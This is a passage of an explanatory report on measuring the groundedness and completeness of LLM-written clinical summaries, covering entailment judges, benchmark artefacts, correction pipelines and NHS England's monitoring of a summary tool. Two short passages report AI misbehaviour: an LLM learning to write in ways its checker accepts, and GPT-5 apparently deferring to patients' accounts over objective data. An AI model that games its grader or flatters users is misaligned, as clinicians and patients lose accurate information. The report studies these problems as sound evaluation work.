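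Fact recall changes less under a permissive judge, because medical inference usually goes from the specific to the general. If a summary mentions only kidney impairment, a clinician can't infer that the creatinine was 400. A permissive judge would therefore make a vague summary look well grounded but not much more complete.

Mixing the two views also makes annotators disagree. If one annotator used the strict column and another the permissive one, they would agree on two of the five claims, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.12, although neither misread anything. Even with a single view, annotators can differ on how certain an inference has to be, as Romanov and Shivade's two radiologists did (kappa 0.78). For NLI4CT, three volunteers relabelled 100 statements and reached a kappa of 0.83. NLI4CT had no neutral label, which removes the boundary the radiologists found hardest, though the two studies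 differ in other ways.

Many evaluations don't specify whether entailment can rely on medical knowledge. MedNLI's instructions told clinicians to use theirs, so models trained on it learn to count inferences that depend on such knowledge as entailment. Liu and colleagues' prompt for Gemini requires the premise to "fully" entail the hypothesis but doesn't mention medical knowledge, so whether it can be used is left to the LLM.

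The middle rule has a practical advantage for discharge summaries. If an LLM infers kidney impairment from a blood test, it adds a diagnosis that no clinician made, and later readers may assume a clinician made it. The inference may well be right, but someone should check it before it enters the record.

### Knowing a medical fact and using it

An LLM may have the relevant medical knowledge and still assign the wrong label. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tested this with 40 premise-hypothesis pairs, ten for each of four kinds of reasoning. For each pair, they also wrote two probes, which are statements for the LLM to classify as true or false. One probe applies the necessary medical fact correctly and the other misapplies it.

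In one pair, a woman with severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin, a diabetes drug, twice a day. The hypothesis is that the treatment should control her blood sugar, lower her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The researchers label this a contradiction because the drug is unsafe for her at that dose. The LLMs nearly always accepted the correct probe, which states this danger.

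The six models tested were OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.2 3B, each prompted with and without a request to reason step by step. The table averages the published accuracies over all six models and both prompts.

| Kind of reasoning | What the LLM has to recognise | Main task | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | Results without a comparison group don't prove that a drug works. | 46% | 93% |
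| Compositional grounding | A drug, a dose and a patient can be an unsafe combination. | 5% | 96% |
| Epistemic verification | Test results can outweigh a clinician's stated diagnosis. | 24% | 93% |
| Risk state abstraction | A rare, severe event can be a greater risk than a common, mild one. | 9% | 86% |

The paper gives overall averages of 25% for the main task and 91.8% for the probes, although the main-task figures in its results table average about 21%. The LLMs gave the same answer 87% of the time when asked repeatedly, so the errors were mostly systematic. The researchers conclude that LLMs hold the medical facts but lack the internal structure to combine them.

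The labels may explain part of the gap. Guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time, so an average of 5% suggests that the LLMs consistently chose another label. All the compositional items are labeled "contradiction", which the paper defines as a premise and hypothesis that can't both be true. But a premise that gives only a prescription arguably doesn't establish its effects, which would make the hypothesis neutral. The paper is also inconsistent about the causal items. Its template labels unsupported causal claims as contradictions, but its discussion treats "neutral" as the correct answer to one of them.

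Other errors are harder to excuse. One premise describes a woman with fever, flank pain, painful urination and a positive urine culture, whose physician suggests a pulled muscle. In some answers, the hypothesis that she had a urinary tract infection was rejected because the physician thought otherwise. In another item, an LLM accepted that pneumonia was "ruled out" because the symptoms made it unlikely.

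A follow-up the next month, *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025), raised the scores by giving the LLMs more specific instructions. It doubled the number of items and used one LLM call to identify the kind of reasoning an item needed, another to apply a procedure written for that kind, and two more to check and correct the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 21% to 80% on epistemic verification and from 12.5% to 48% on compositional grounding. Some of this gain may come from giving the LLM the benchmark's labelling rules, since the causal procedure includes an instruction to label unsupported causal claims as contradictions.

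The follow-up used four of the original six models. There seem to be no published results for models released in 2026, and today's models would probably weigh the evidence better. But better reasoning wouldn't settle whether the metformin hypothesis is neutral or contradicted, because that depends on how those labels are defined.

### Rewording a statement

A reliable entailment model should give the same label to two statements with the same meaning, and change its label when the meaning changes. The most accurate of the first models tested on NLI4CT labeled 64.2% of the statements correctly, compared with 85% for human volunteers on the sample they labeled. The best F1 among these models was 0.644, slightly below the 0.67 from always answering "entailment".

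In a 2023 competition on the same data, the best system had an F1 of 0.856. In *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024) then tested whether such results held up when the wording changed. They produced 5,000 new statements by using an LLM to rewrite the 500 test statements in several ways, correcting the rewrites by hand, and adding dictionary definitions to some statements. For example, in a statement that a trial treatment "lasts a total of 14 days", the duration became two weeks, which keeps the meaning, or three hours, which changes it.

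They calculated two scores:

- Consistency is the share of statements with an unchanged meaning for which the system's answer also stayed the same, whether or not it was right.
- Faithfulness is the share of statements with a changed meaning for which the system changed its answer, counting only those where its original answer was right. (This is a different use of the word from "faithfulness" as a synonym for groundedness.)

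The table shows five of the 25 systems:

| Model | F1 on original statements | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| SOLAR, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

GPT-4 and DeBERTa have almost equal F1 scores, but after judging an original statement correctly, DeBERTa failed to change its answer for about a third of the altered versions, compared with 5% for GPT-4. In a groundedness check, this failure would let a wrong dose or duration pass because the rest of the sentence is right.

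Average consistency over all 25 systems was only 0.67, so changes that kept the meaning often reversed the answer. In *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2026) found in an error analysis that their own system, based on SOLAR without fine-tuning, tended to take shortcuts on such rewordings. Low consistency is a problem when a hospital compares two summary-writing LLMs, since the one that paraphrases more could get a different score for the same facts. These systems are from early 2024, so a hospital would need to repeat the test on its own judge, which it could do by rewording a few dozen claims whose labels it already knows.

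### High scores without the premise

A model can do fairly well on MedNLI without seeing the patient's notes. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 62.6% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

The classifier could do this because the clinicians who wrote the hypotheses had habits, which researchers call annotation artefacts. To write a false statement about an intensive care patient, they often described good health, with phrases such as "normal head CT" or "no history of falls". For a true statement, they often replaced a specific term with a general one, such as "antibiotic" for clindamycin. For a statement that might be true, they often added a common condition or a plausible cause, such as obesity or smoking. Of the pairs that matched the "good health" pattern, 83.8% were contradictions,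 so the classifier was best at contradictions, finding 73% of them but only 54% of the entailments.

Herlihy and Rudinger then used an algorithm to separate the easy pairs from the difficult ones. On the difficult test pairs, the classifier's score fell from 63% to 40%.

A high MedNLI score is therefore weak evidence that a model compares the hypothesis with the premise. This matters most for models trained on MedNLI, which have more opportunity to learn the clinicians' habits than an LLM that has never trained on these pairs. In practice, a model that has learned to associate "normal" with contradiction might also wrongly flag some of the many correct statements about normal findings in discharge summaries.

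NLI4CT has a similar problem, although its annotators tried to write true and false statements in the same style. BERT, an early transformer, was right on 60.6% of the statements without the trial reports and 55.0% with them. Always answering "entailment" would be right only 50% of the time, so the wording of the statements must have given BERT some information. The researchers nevertheless argue that the dataset contains few artefacts, because BERT's F1 without the reports (0.626) was below that of always answering "entailment".

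A hospital can test whether an entailment model relies on how plausible a claim sounds by pairing the claims from one patient's summary with another patient's notes. The model should reject nearly all the specific claims. If many still pass, it is relying on plausibility.

### Records that contradict themselves

Suppose an admission note reads "Allergic to penicillin" and a nursing note reads "No known drug allergies". The first note entails the claim that the patient is allergic to penicillin, and the second contradicts it. If the checker keeps only the best-matching passage for each claim, it will give the highest score both to a summary that reports the allergy and to one that denies it.

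The most useful summary would mention the conflict. But no single passage entails "The notes disagree about a penicillin allergy", so the checker might reject this claim while accepting either of the others.

Some conflicts appear only when the judge combines two facts. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* gives the example of a patient who weighs 150 kg and has a body mass index of 17. Each number is possible alone, but together they imply a height of almost three metres. A checker that compares each claim with one sentence at a time would accept both.

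One solution is to rank the evidence, as Jullien and colleagues do in their procedure for epistemic verification. Objective measurements come first, followed by diagnostic criteria, observations, interpretations and finally patients' own reports. When two statements conflict, the LLM discards the lower-ranked one, or answers "neutral" if it can't resolve the conflict. This works for the patient with the positive urine culture, but it could fail for the allergy, because the patient may be the only person who remembers the reaction.

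LLMs also differ in how they resolve conflicts without such instructions. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports how four LLMs answered medical cases after the researchers added contradictory information. GPT-5 changed its answer in nine cases, and the other three LLMs remained correct in five of them. The researchers suggest that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it defer to patients' accounts over objective data, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

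Ranking also changes what the score measures, because a judge that discards part of the source partly determines what counts as true of the patient. For allergies and other facts that affect safety, it is probably better to report both labels and let a clinician resolve the conflict.

### Facts held in tables

Much of a hospital record consists of tables of blood pressures, laboratory results and drug doses. An intensive care patient can have thousands of entries, and checking a claim about them may require counting them or sorting them by time, which entailment models aren't designed to do. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns the claim into a database query instead.

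Suppose the claim is "The patient was given a vasodilator at least twice". The system works as follows:

1. Software finds the medical terms in the claim and matches them to a standard vocabulary, so that "blood thinner" and "anticoagulant" get the same code.
2. An LLM writes a query in SQL, a language for searching databases. It receives the claim, the codes and the column headings of the tables, but none of the patient's data. It also states how many matching rows would make the claim true, in this case two or more.
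3. The hospital's own computer runs the query on the patient's tables and on a collection of 7.3 million general medical facts. One of these facts is that nitroprusside is a vasodilator, so the query finds the drug even though the record never calls it one.
4. If the number of matching rows is in the stated range, the claim is true, and otherwise it is false. If there are no matching rows, the answer is "Not Enough Information".

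A reviewer can check the rows the query returned, which are better evidence than a probability. The collection of medical facts also makes the system's permissive view explicit, because the system can use only the inferences in the collection.

Zhang and colleagues generated 4,250 claims about 100 hospital admissions from 20 templates and tested DOSSIER on them. With Claude 2 writing the queries, DOSSIER was right on 75.1% of the claims. Without the medical facts and term matching, its accuracy was 55.0%. MedAlpaca, a small medical LLM that received rows from the patient's tables directly, scored 37.3%. The comparison with MedAlpaca favours DOSSIER because Claude 2 was a much stronger model. The researchers used small LLMs for the direct approach because they could run them locally, without sending patient records to an outside company.

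The system gives the same answer whether a query finds nothing because it was badly written or because the record has no relevant data. The rule for empty results also makes negative claims difficult to confirm. If the patient never received warfarin, the query finds no rows, so the system can't confirm the correct claim "The patient did not receive warfarin". The LLM never receives the tables, but it does receive the claims, which contain private information when they come from a real patient's discharge summary. The hospital would therefore still need an LLM that it can trust with patient data.

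## How are the scores used to build and monitor clinical tools?

Developers use groundedness and relevance scores to compare models, correct drafts and train LLMs to make fewer errors. Hospitals can use the scores to monitor a tool once it is in use. Unsupported claims are rare in good summaries, so even a fairly accurate checker can raise more false alarms than correct ones.

### When most flags are wrong

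Suppose a hospital's summaries contain 1,000 claims and the source notes don't support 40 of them. The checker flags 80% of the unsupported claims (its sensitivity) and accepts 95% of the supported ones (its specificity). FACTEHR's sensitivity and specificity are the other way round because "entailed" was the positive result there.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 32 | 8 | 40 |
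| Supported claims | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the checker's 80 flags are correct, and it misses 8 unsupported claims. The flags are still useful to a reviewer, who can find 80% of the unsupported claims by checking the 8% of claims that are flagged. But the measured groundedness is 92%, while the true figure is 96%.

If the hospital knows the checker's error rates, it can correct the measured figure. The flags consist of the unsupported claims that the checker catches and the supported claims that it wrongly rejects:

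measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate of unsupported claims gives:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

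The result depends heavily on the specificity. The same 80 flags would give an estimated true rate of 1.4% if the specificity were 93% instead of 95%, and 6.5% if it were 97%. To estimate the specificity to within two percentage points, the hospital would need clinicians to label about 460 supported claims from its own summaries.

### Comparing models

The correction matters less when a developer only wants to know which of two models is better. If the checker has the same error rates on both models' texts, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.75 in the example, so the ranking is still correct.

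In *BioMamba*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared Mamba2, a family of general language models, with a version they had trained further on a mixture of text that was 80% medical abstracts. They trained both versions to write the discharge sections of a hospital note from its admission sections, then tested whether the adapted version contradicted the admission text more often.

Two entailment models trained on MultiNLI checked each text. The check flagged a text only if both models gave contradiction a probability above 0.7. The table shows the share of texts flagged for the largest version, with 500 texts per cell. The settings differ in how much randomness they allow in word choice.

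| Setting | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| No randomness | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| Some randomness | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| More randomness | 9.4% | 7.0% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the extra training didn't make contradictions systematically more common, and that the adapted model was more stable when randomness was increased. The second conclusion is weaker, because it rests on one of three comparisons, and the 95% intervals there overlap (7.1–12.3% and 5.1–9.6%).

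Flagging a text only when two models agree it is bad reduces false alarms but misses more errors. If each model wrongly flagged 5% of good texts and caught 80% of bad ones, and their mistakes were independent, the pair would wrongly flag 0.25% of good texts and catch 64% of bad ones. Two models trained on the same dataset probably share many mistakes, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

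The rates in the table also can't be taken as the share of texts with real contradictions. A check with a specificity of 93% would flag 7% of texts even if none contained a contradiction. One likely cause of false alarms is that a patient's condition can change during a hospital stay, so "no chest pain" at discharge can look like a contradiction of "chest pain" on admission. The check can also miss invented content, because a new diagnosis that the admission text never mentions is classed as neutral and isn't counted. Yue and colleagues describe the check as a proxy for factuality, not a clinician's audit.

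Developers can also compare ways of using the same model. Liu and colleagues had three small LLMs rephrase 4.6 million hospital notes, either whole or in chunks. But their LLM judge compared the two methods on only five long notes. The table adds Mistral's results to the Llama results given earlier. The last column is the number of facts multiplied by the share that failed, so it is approximate.

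| LLM and method | Fact precision | Fact recall | Facts per note | Unsupported facts per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, whole note | 0.90 | 0.31 | 101 | 10 |
| Llama, in chunks | 0.87 | 0.79 | 297 | 39 |
| Mistral, whole note | 0.96 | 0.72 | 186 | 8 |
| Mistral, in chunks | 0.94 | 0.78 | 251 | 16 |

Precision fell by only two to four percentage points when notes were split into chunks, but the number of unsupported facts doubled for Mistral and quadrupled for Llama. Liu and colleagues suggest that an LLM given only part of a note invents plausible details because the real ones are in another chunk.

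A much larger test supports the finding about recall, which came from only five notes. Liu and colleagues trained separate models to make predictions from the rephrased notes. These models predicted deaths and readmissions about as well as models trained on the original notes, but their F1 scores were 4–10% lower for assigning diagnosis codes, which requires fine detail. Rephrasing the notes in chunks closed much of this gap. The coding test used the records of about 122,000 patients, so the loss of detail is unlikely to be limited to the five notes.

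### Correcting drafts

A checker can also edit a summary before a clinician reads it. Nagar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *uMedSum*, describe a system that first removes unsupported content and then adds missing information:

1. An LLM writes a draft.
2. An entailment model compares each sentence with the source. A sentence stays if its entailment probability is above 0.9. It goes if the neutral and contradiction probabilities add up to more than 0.8, which means an entailment probability below 0.2.
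3. An LLM splits the sentences in between into single facts, and the system keeps the facts with an entailment probability above 0.5.
4. Software picks two key sentences from the source and compares their embeddings with those of key phrases in the remaining summary. A key sentence counts as missing if its highest similarity is 0.4 or lower.
5. Software inserts the missing sentences word for word, wherever a small language model rates the result as most fluent.

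In the worked example, step 2 would remove G3, the false statement about chest pain, but fact recall would improve only if step 4 picked out a fact such as the penicillin allergy.

Removing sentences can leave a summary nearly empty. In one of Nagar and colleagues' examples, the entailment model rejected three of the four sentences in a draft radiology summary. One was "No pneumothorax", which the model correctly rejected with a contradiction probability of 99.9%, since the report mentioned a small pneumothorax. But the system deleted the sentence instead of correcting it, so the final summary didn't mention the pneumothorax.

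The next stage should have restored some of the lost content. It selected a key sentence about a feeding tube that had slipped and needed advancing. But it found no key phrases in the short summary to compare with that sentence, and it reported nothing missing. The final summary was "Left basilar atelectasis", a partly collapsed area of lung. Its fact precision is 1, but a doctor who relied on it wouldn't know about the tube or the pneumothorax. Nagar and colleagues suggest adding more content when the system has removed a lot.

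Two orthopaedic surgeons compared uMedSum's summaries of 60 radiology reports with summaries from a simpler GPT-4 prompt, without knowing which was which. In straightforward cases, they had no overall preference. In difficult cases, where at least one surgeon had found invented or missing information in either summary, they preferred uMedSum 46% of the time and the simpler prompt 8%. They considered both summaries inadequate in 23% of these cases.

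This result is weaker than the sixfold difference suggests. The published percentages for difficult cases fit a total of 13, which would mean six preferences against one. uMedSum also used a more elaborate prompt for its first draft, so the comparison doesn't show how much the entailment model contributed.

### Training on a checker's corrections

Correcting each draft adds time to every summary request. A developer can instead use the corrections to train the LLM. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on patient instructions written from the hospital-course section of the discharge summary.

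In the first approach, a detector marks suspected errors in a draft and the LLM revises it. This repeats until the detector finds no errors or the process reaches a limit. One detector used MedCAT, a program that matches medical terms in the summary to those in the source, and the other was an LLM with detailed instructions for marking errors, so neither was an entailment model.

The second approach pairs each draft with its revision and marks the revision as preferred. Training on these pairs makes the LLM more likely to write text like the revisions and less likely to write text like the drafts. After training, the LLM writes each summary once, without a detector.

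Clinicians who didn't know which method had produced each summary then marked the errors. The table shows their counts for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision with the LLM detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Training on preferred texts | 7 | 8 | 15 |
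| Training on clinicians' texts | 50 | 7 | 57 |

Training an LLM on preferred texts removed two-thirds of the unsupported statements but none of the contradictions. Having an LLM revise its draft reduced contradictions even without a detector, probably because it compared the draft with the source a second time, which the trained LLM does not do.

Training the LLM on clinicians' own texts nearly doubled the errors, perhaps because it learned to add facts missing from its source, as the clinicians had.

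The total of 15 is the best evidence in these studies that an automatic checker can produce an improvement that clinicians also find. Clinicians' average relevance rating also rose from 3.23 to 3.90, so the summaries don't seem to have improved just by saying less. The difference between 29 and 22 errors is less convincing, since chance could easily produce it. The published counts for revision and preference training each come from the better detector for that method, which probably makes both methods look slightly better than they are. The benefit also varied by model. One clinician's counts fell from 26 to 13 for a smaller Llama model but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma 3.

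### Why the checker shouldn't grade its own corrections

If a system deletes every claim a checker flags as unsupported, the same checker will give the remaining text a perfect score. In the earlier example, deleting the 80 flagged claims leaves 920, of which 8 are unsupported. True groundedness rises from 96% to 99.1%, but the checker's score is 100%. The deletions also remove 48 supported claims, which a groundedness score doesn't measure.

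Deleting every claim the checker flags would raise its score to 100% even if the checker were useless. If it flagged 8% of claims at random, deleting them would leave true groundedness at about 96%, but the checker would flag none of the remaining claims. A higher score from the checker that guided the changes is therefore almost no evidence of improvement.

Training can have the same effect less directly, because an LLM may learn to write in ways that the checker accepts, such as copying more of the source.

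Nagar and colleagues knew of this problem and ranked their methods both with and without the entailment score. uMedSum came first in both rankings, but the one without the entailment score still included SummaC, which also uses an entailment model, so it wasn't fully independent. With GPT-4 on doctor–patient conversations, adding uMedSum to the best prompt raised the entailment score from 0.78 to 0.92 but lowered ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording with a clinician's text, from 0.56 to 0.42. The summaries weren't necessarily worse, since a good paraphrase also lowers ROUGE-L.

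The surgeons' preferences give little support to the entailment score either. The correlation between the two was −0.17, so the surgeons, if anything, slightly preferred summaries with lower scores. Nagar and colleagues point out that the scores varied very little, which makes the correlation hard to interpret.

A developer can reduce the problem by using one checker to correct the text and another to measure the results. The two checkers can still share a bias, so clinicians who don't know which system wrote each text should make the final comparison, as in the study by Seethakantha and colleagues.

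### Monitoring a summary tool at NHS England

A hospital that adopts a tool has to keep checking it, because suppliers replace their LLMs and developers change their prompts. The UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers test how such changes could be regulated. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes NHS England's account of testing Safe Summarisation, a tool that drafts summaries of hospital stays. The tests used synthetic notes, like those from the NHS England pipeline described earlier.

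The tool first has an LLM copy relevant quotes from the notes, and software checks that the quotes match the original text. Further LLM calls turn the quotes into a four-part summary and list points for the clinician to check. The clinician can accept each part, edit it or have it rewritten.

NHS England monitored the summaries with an LLM judge, Claude 3.7, instead of an entailment model. Groundedness was the share of sentences the judge labelled as directly supported by the notes. For completeness, the judge inferred which points a good summary should include, then estimated the share the summary covered. It also scored conciseness, readability and toxicity.

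To measure random variation, NHS England ran one set of notes through the summary tool and the judge 500 times. Groundedness stayed at 1.0 in every run, while completeness varied widely. Some of this variation may come from the judge, which could choose different required points each time. NHS England concluded that this way of measuring completeness was probably inadequate.

NHS England takes the constant groundedness score as a sign that the tool's safeguards worked. They may have, but a judge that accepted every sentence would produce the same result. The team hadn't calibrated the judge, Claude 3.7, which also wrote the summaries in the standard version of the tool. Adding known errors to some summaries would show whether the judge can detect them.

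The team also suggested running the tool several times and keeping the summary with the best readability and conciseness scores. If the judge hasn't been calibrated, this could select the summaries that it scored too high.

The scores detected deliberate changes to the tool. When NHS England replaced Claude 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the writer, completeness and conciseness improved but readability fell, apparently because the newer model included more information. Telling the LLM to write as a senior consultant raised completeness, and telling it to write as an administrative assistant raised readability. NHS England compared scores at a 5% significance level using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With five independent scores, each comparison would have about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, so a team should repeat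 a surprising result before acting on it.

Changes in the patients were harder to detect. NHS England added an invented disease to the second half of a four-week set of notes, and none of the scores revealed it. The researchers suggest that the LLM inferred what it needed from the surrounding text, and that the judge was equally unfamiliar with the disease. Completeness did not fall until they removed the patients' symptoms and other context, leaving only the references to the disease.

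A summary that reports an unfamiliar disease correctly is grounded, and its score should stay the same, so the first result isn't necessarily a failure of the judge. The second result also has a simpler explanation, which NHS England acknowledges. The notes contained less information. The tests therefore show that steady scores can't rule out a change in the patients or their illnesses. NHS England recommends monitoring the incoming notes directly and collecting quick feedback from users.

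Real consultations can also be harder than synthetic ones. The same MHRA report describes TORTUS, a tool already in use that writes notes from consultations and has a safeguard against hallucinations. The company monitors the tool by calculating precision and recall on the final notes. With the safeguard on, precision was 0.998 on synthetic data and 0.989 in real use, so the share of content that failed was about five times as high with real patients.

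### Measuring completeness with clinicians' questions

NHS England's replacement for the completeness score uses 49 fixed questions. Clinicians read synthetic records, decided which facts a good summary should contain, and wrote questions that those facts would answer. The questions cover symptoms, test results, diagnoses, medicines, follow-up and what the patient's GP needs to do. An LLM answers each question from the notes and again from the summary. BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings, then measures how similar the two answers are.

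| Rescaled similarity | Interpretation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.70 | The answers agree well. | None |
| 0.40 to 0.70 | They match partly. | Flag for review |
| Below 0.40 | The summary has probably lost or invented information. | Refer to a clinician |

The summary scores 0 on any question that the notes answer but it doesn't. One question asks about allergies, so the summary in the worked example would get a 0 there for leaving out the penicillin allergy. The score for each question has to remain visible, because the average would still be 0.98 if the other 48 answers matched perfectly.

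Fixed questions also mean that the judge no longer determines what matters on each run. But BERTScore, like other embedding-based methods, could miss a wrong dose. An entailment model could compare the answers instead, with the summary's answer as the premise and the notes' answer as the hypothesis. A hospital would need to test the thresholds for either method against its own clinicians' judgements.

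A related NHS England project measures how much clinicians edit each draft before accepting it. More editing after an update suggests that the drafts have got worse. Less editing could mean that the drafts have improved or that the clinicians have stopped checking carefully. Independent reviews of some of the accepted summaries would help distinguish the two. If editing falls while the reviewers find as many errors as before, the clinicians are probably relying on the tool too much.

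### What a team should record and check

A groundedness score can change because the summaries changed or because the measurement did. To tell which, a team needs a record of how it produced each score:

| Record | Check |
|---|---|
| The versions of the LLM that writes and the model that judges | After changing the judge, score the same stored summaries with both versions. Any difference comes from the judge. |
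| Which text is the premise, and which notes it includes | Add an invented sentence to a test summary. Groundedness should fall. |
| The method and prompt for splitting claims | Compare the number of claims per summary before and after an update. |
| The threshold for accepting a claim | Measure sensitivity and specificity again if the threshold changes. |
| Clinicians' labels on a local sample | Include claims that the checker accepted as well as those it flagged. |
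| The severity of each error | Count serious errors per document, and report them separately for each section. |

Clinicians need to label some accepted claims because labeling only the flagged ones doesn't measure how many errors the checker missed. In the example with 1,000 claims, they could label all 80 flagged claims and a random 300 of the 920 accepted ones. If they found 32 errors in the first group and 3 in the second, the estimated total would be 32 + 920 × 3/300, or about 41 errors. This gives an estimated error rate of 4.1% without assuming any error rates for the checker. The estimate is uncertain, because 3 errors in 300 claims are consistent with a total of about 34 to 59.

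The same 4% rate can reflect harmless additions or dangerous mistakes. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, 44% of the unsupported sentences and 16.7% of the omissions were major errors, which could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. NHS England recommends counting critical errors per document, because an LLM can lower its errors per word by writing more. However, NHS England's own tests didn't measure severity. They also scored each summary as a whole, although errors in the Asgari study were most common in the assessment and plan. A hospital could ask the clinicians who label its sample to grade the severity of each error, which would add about 35 judgements in the example.
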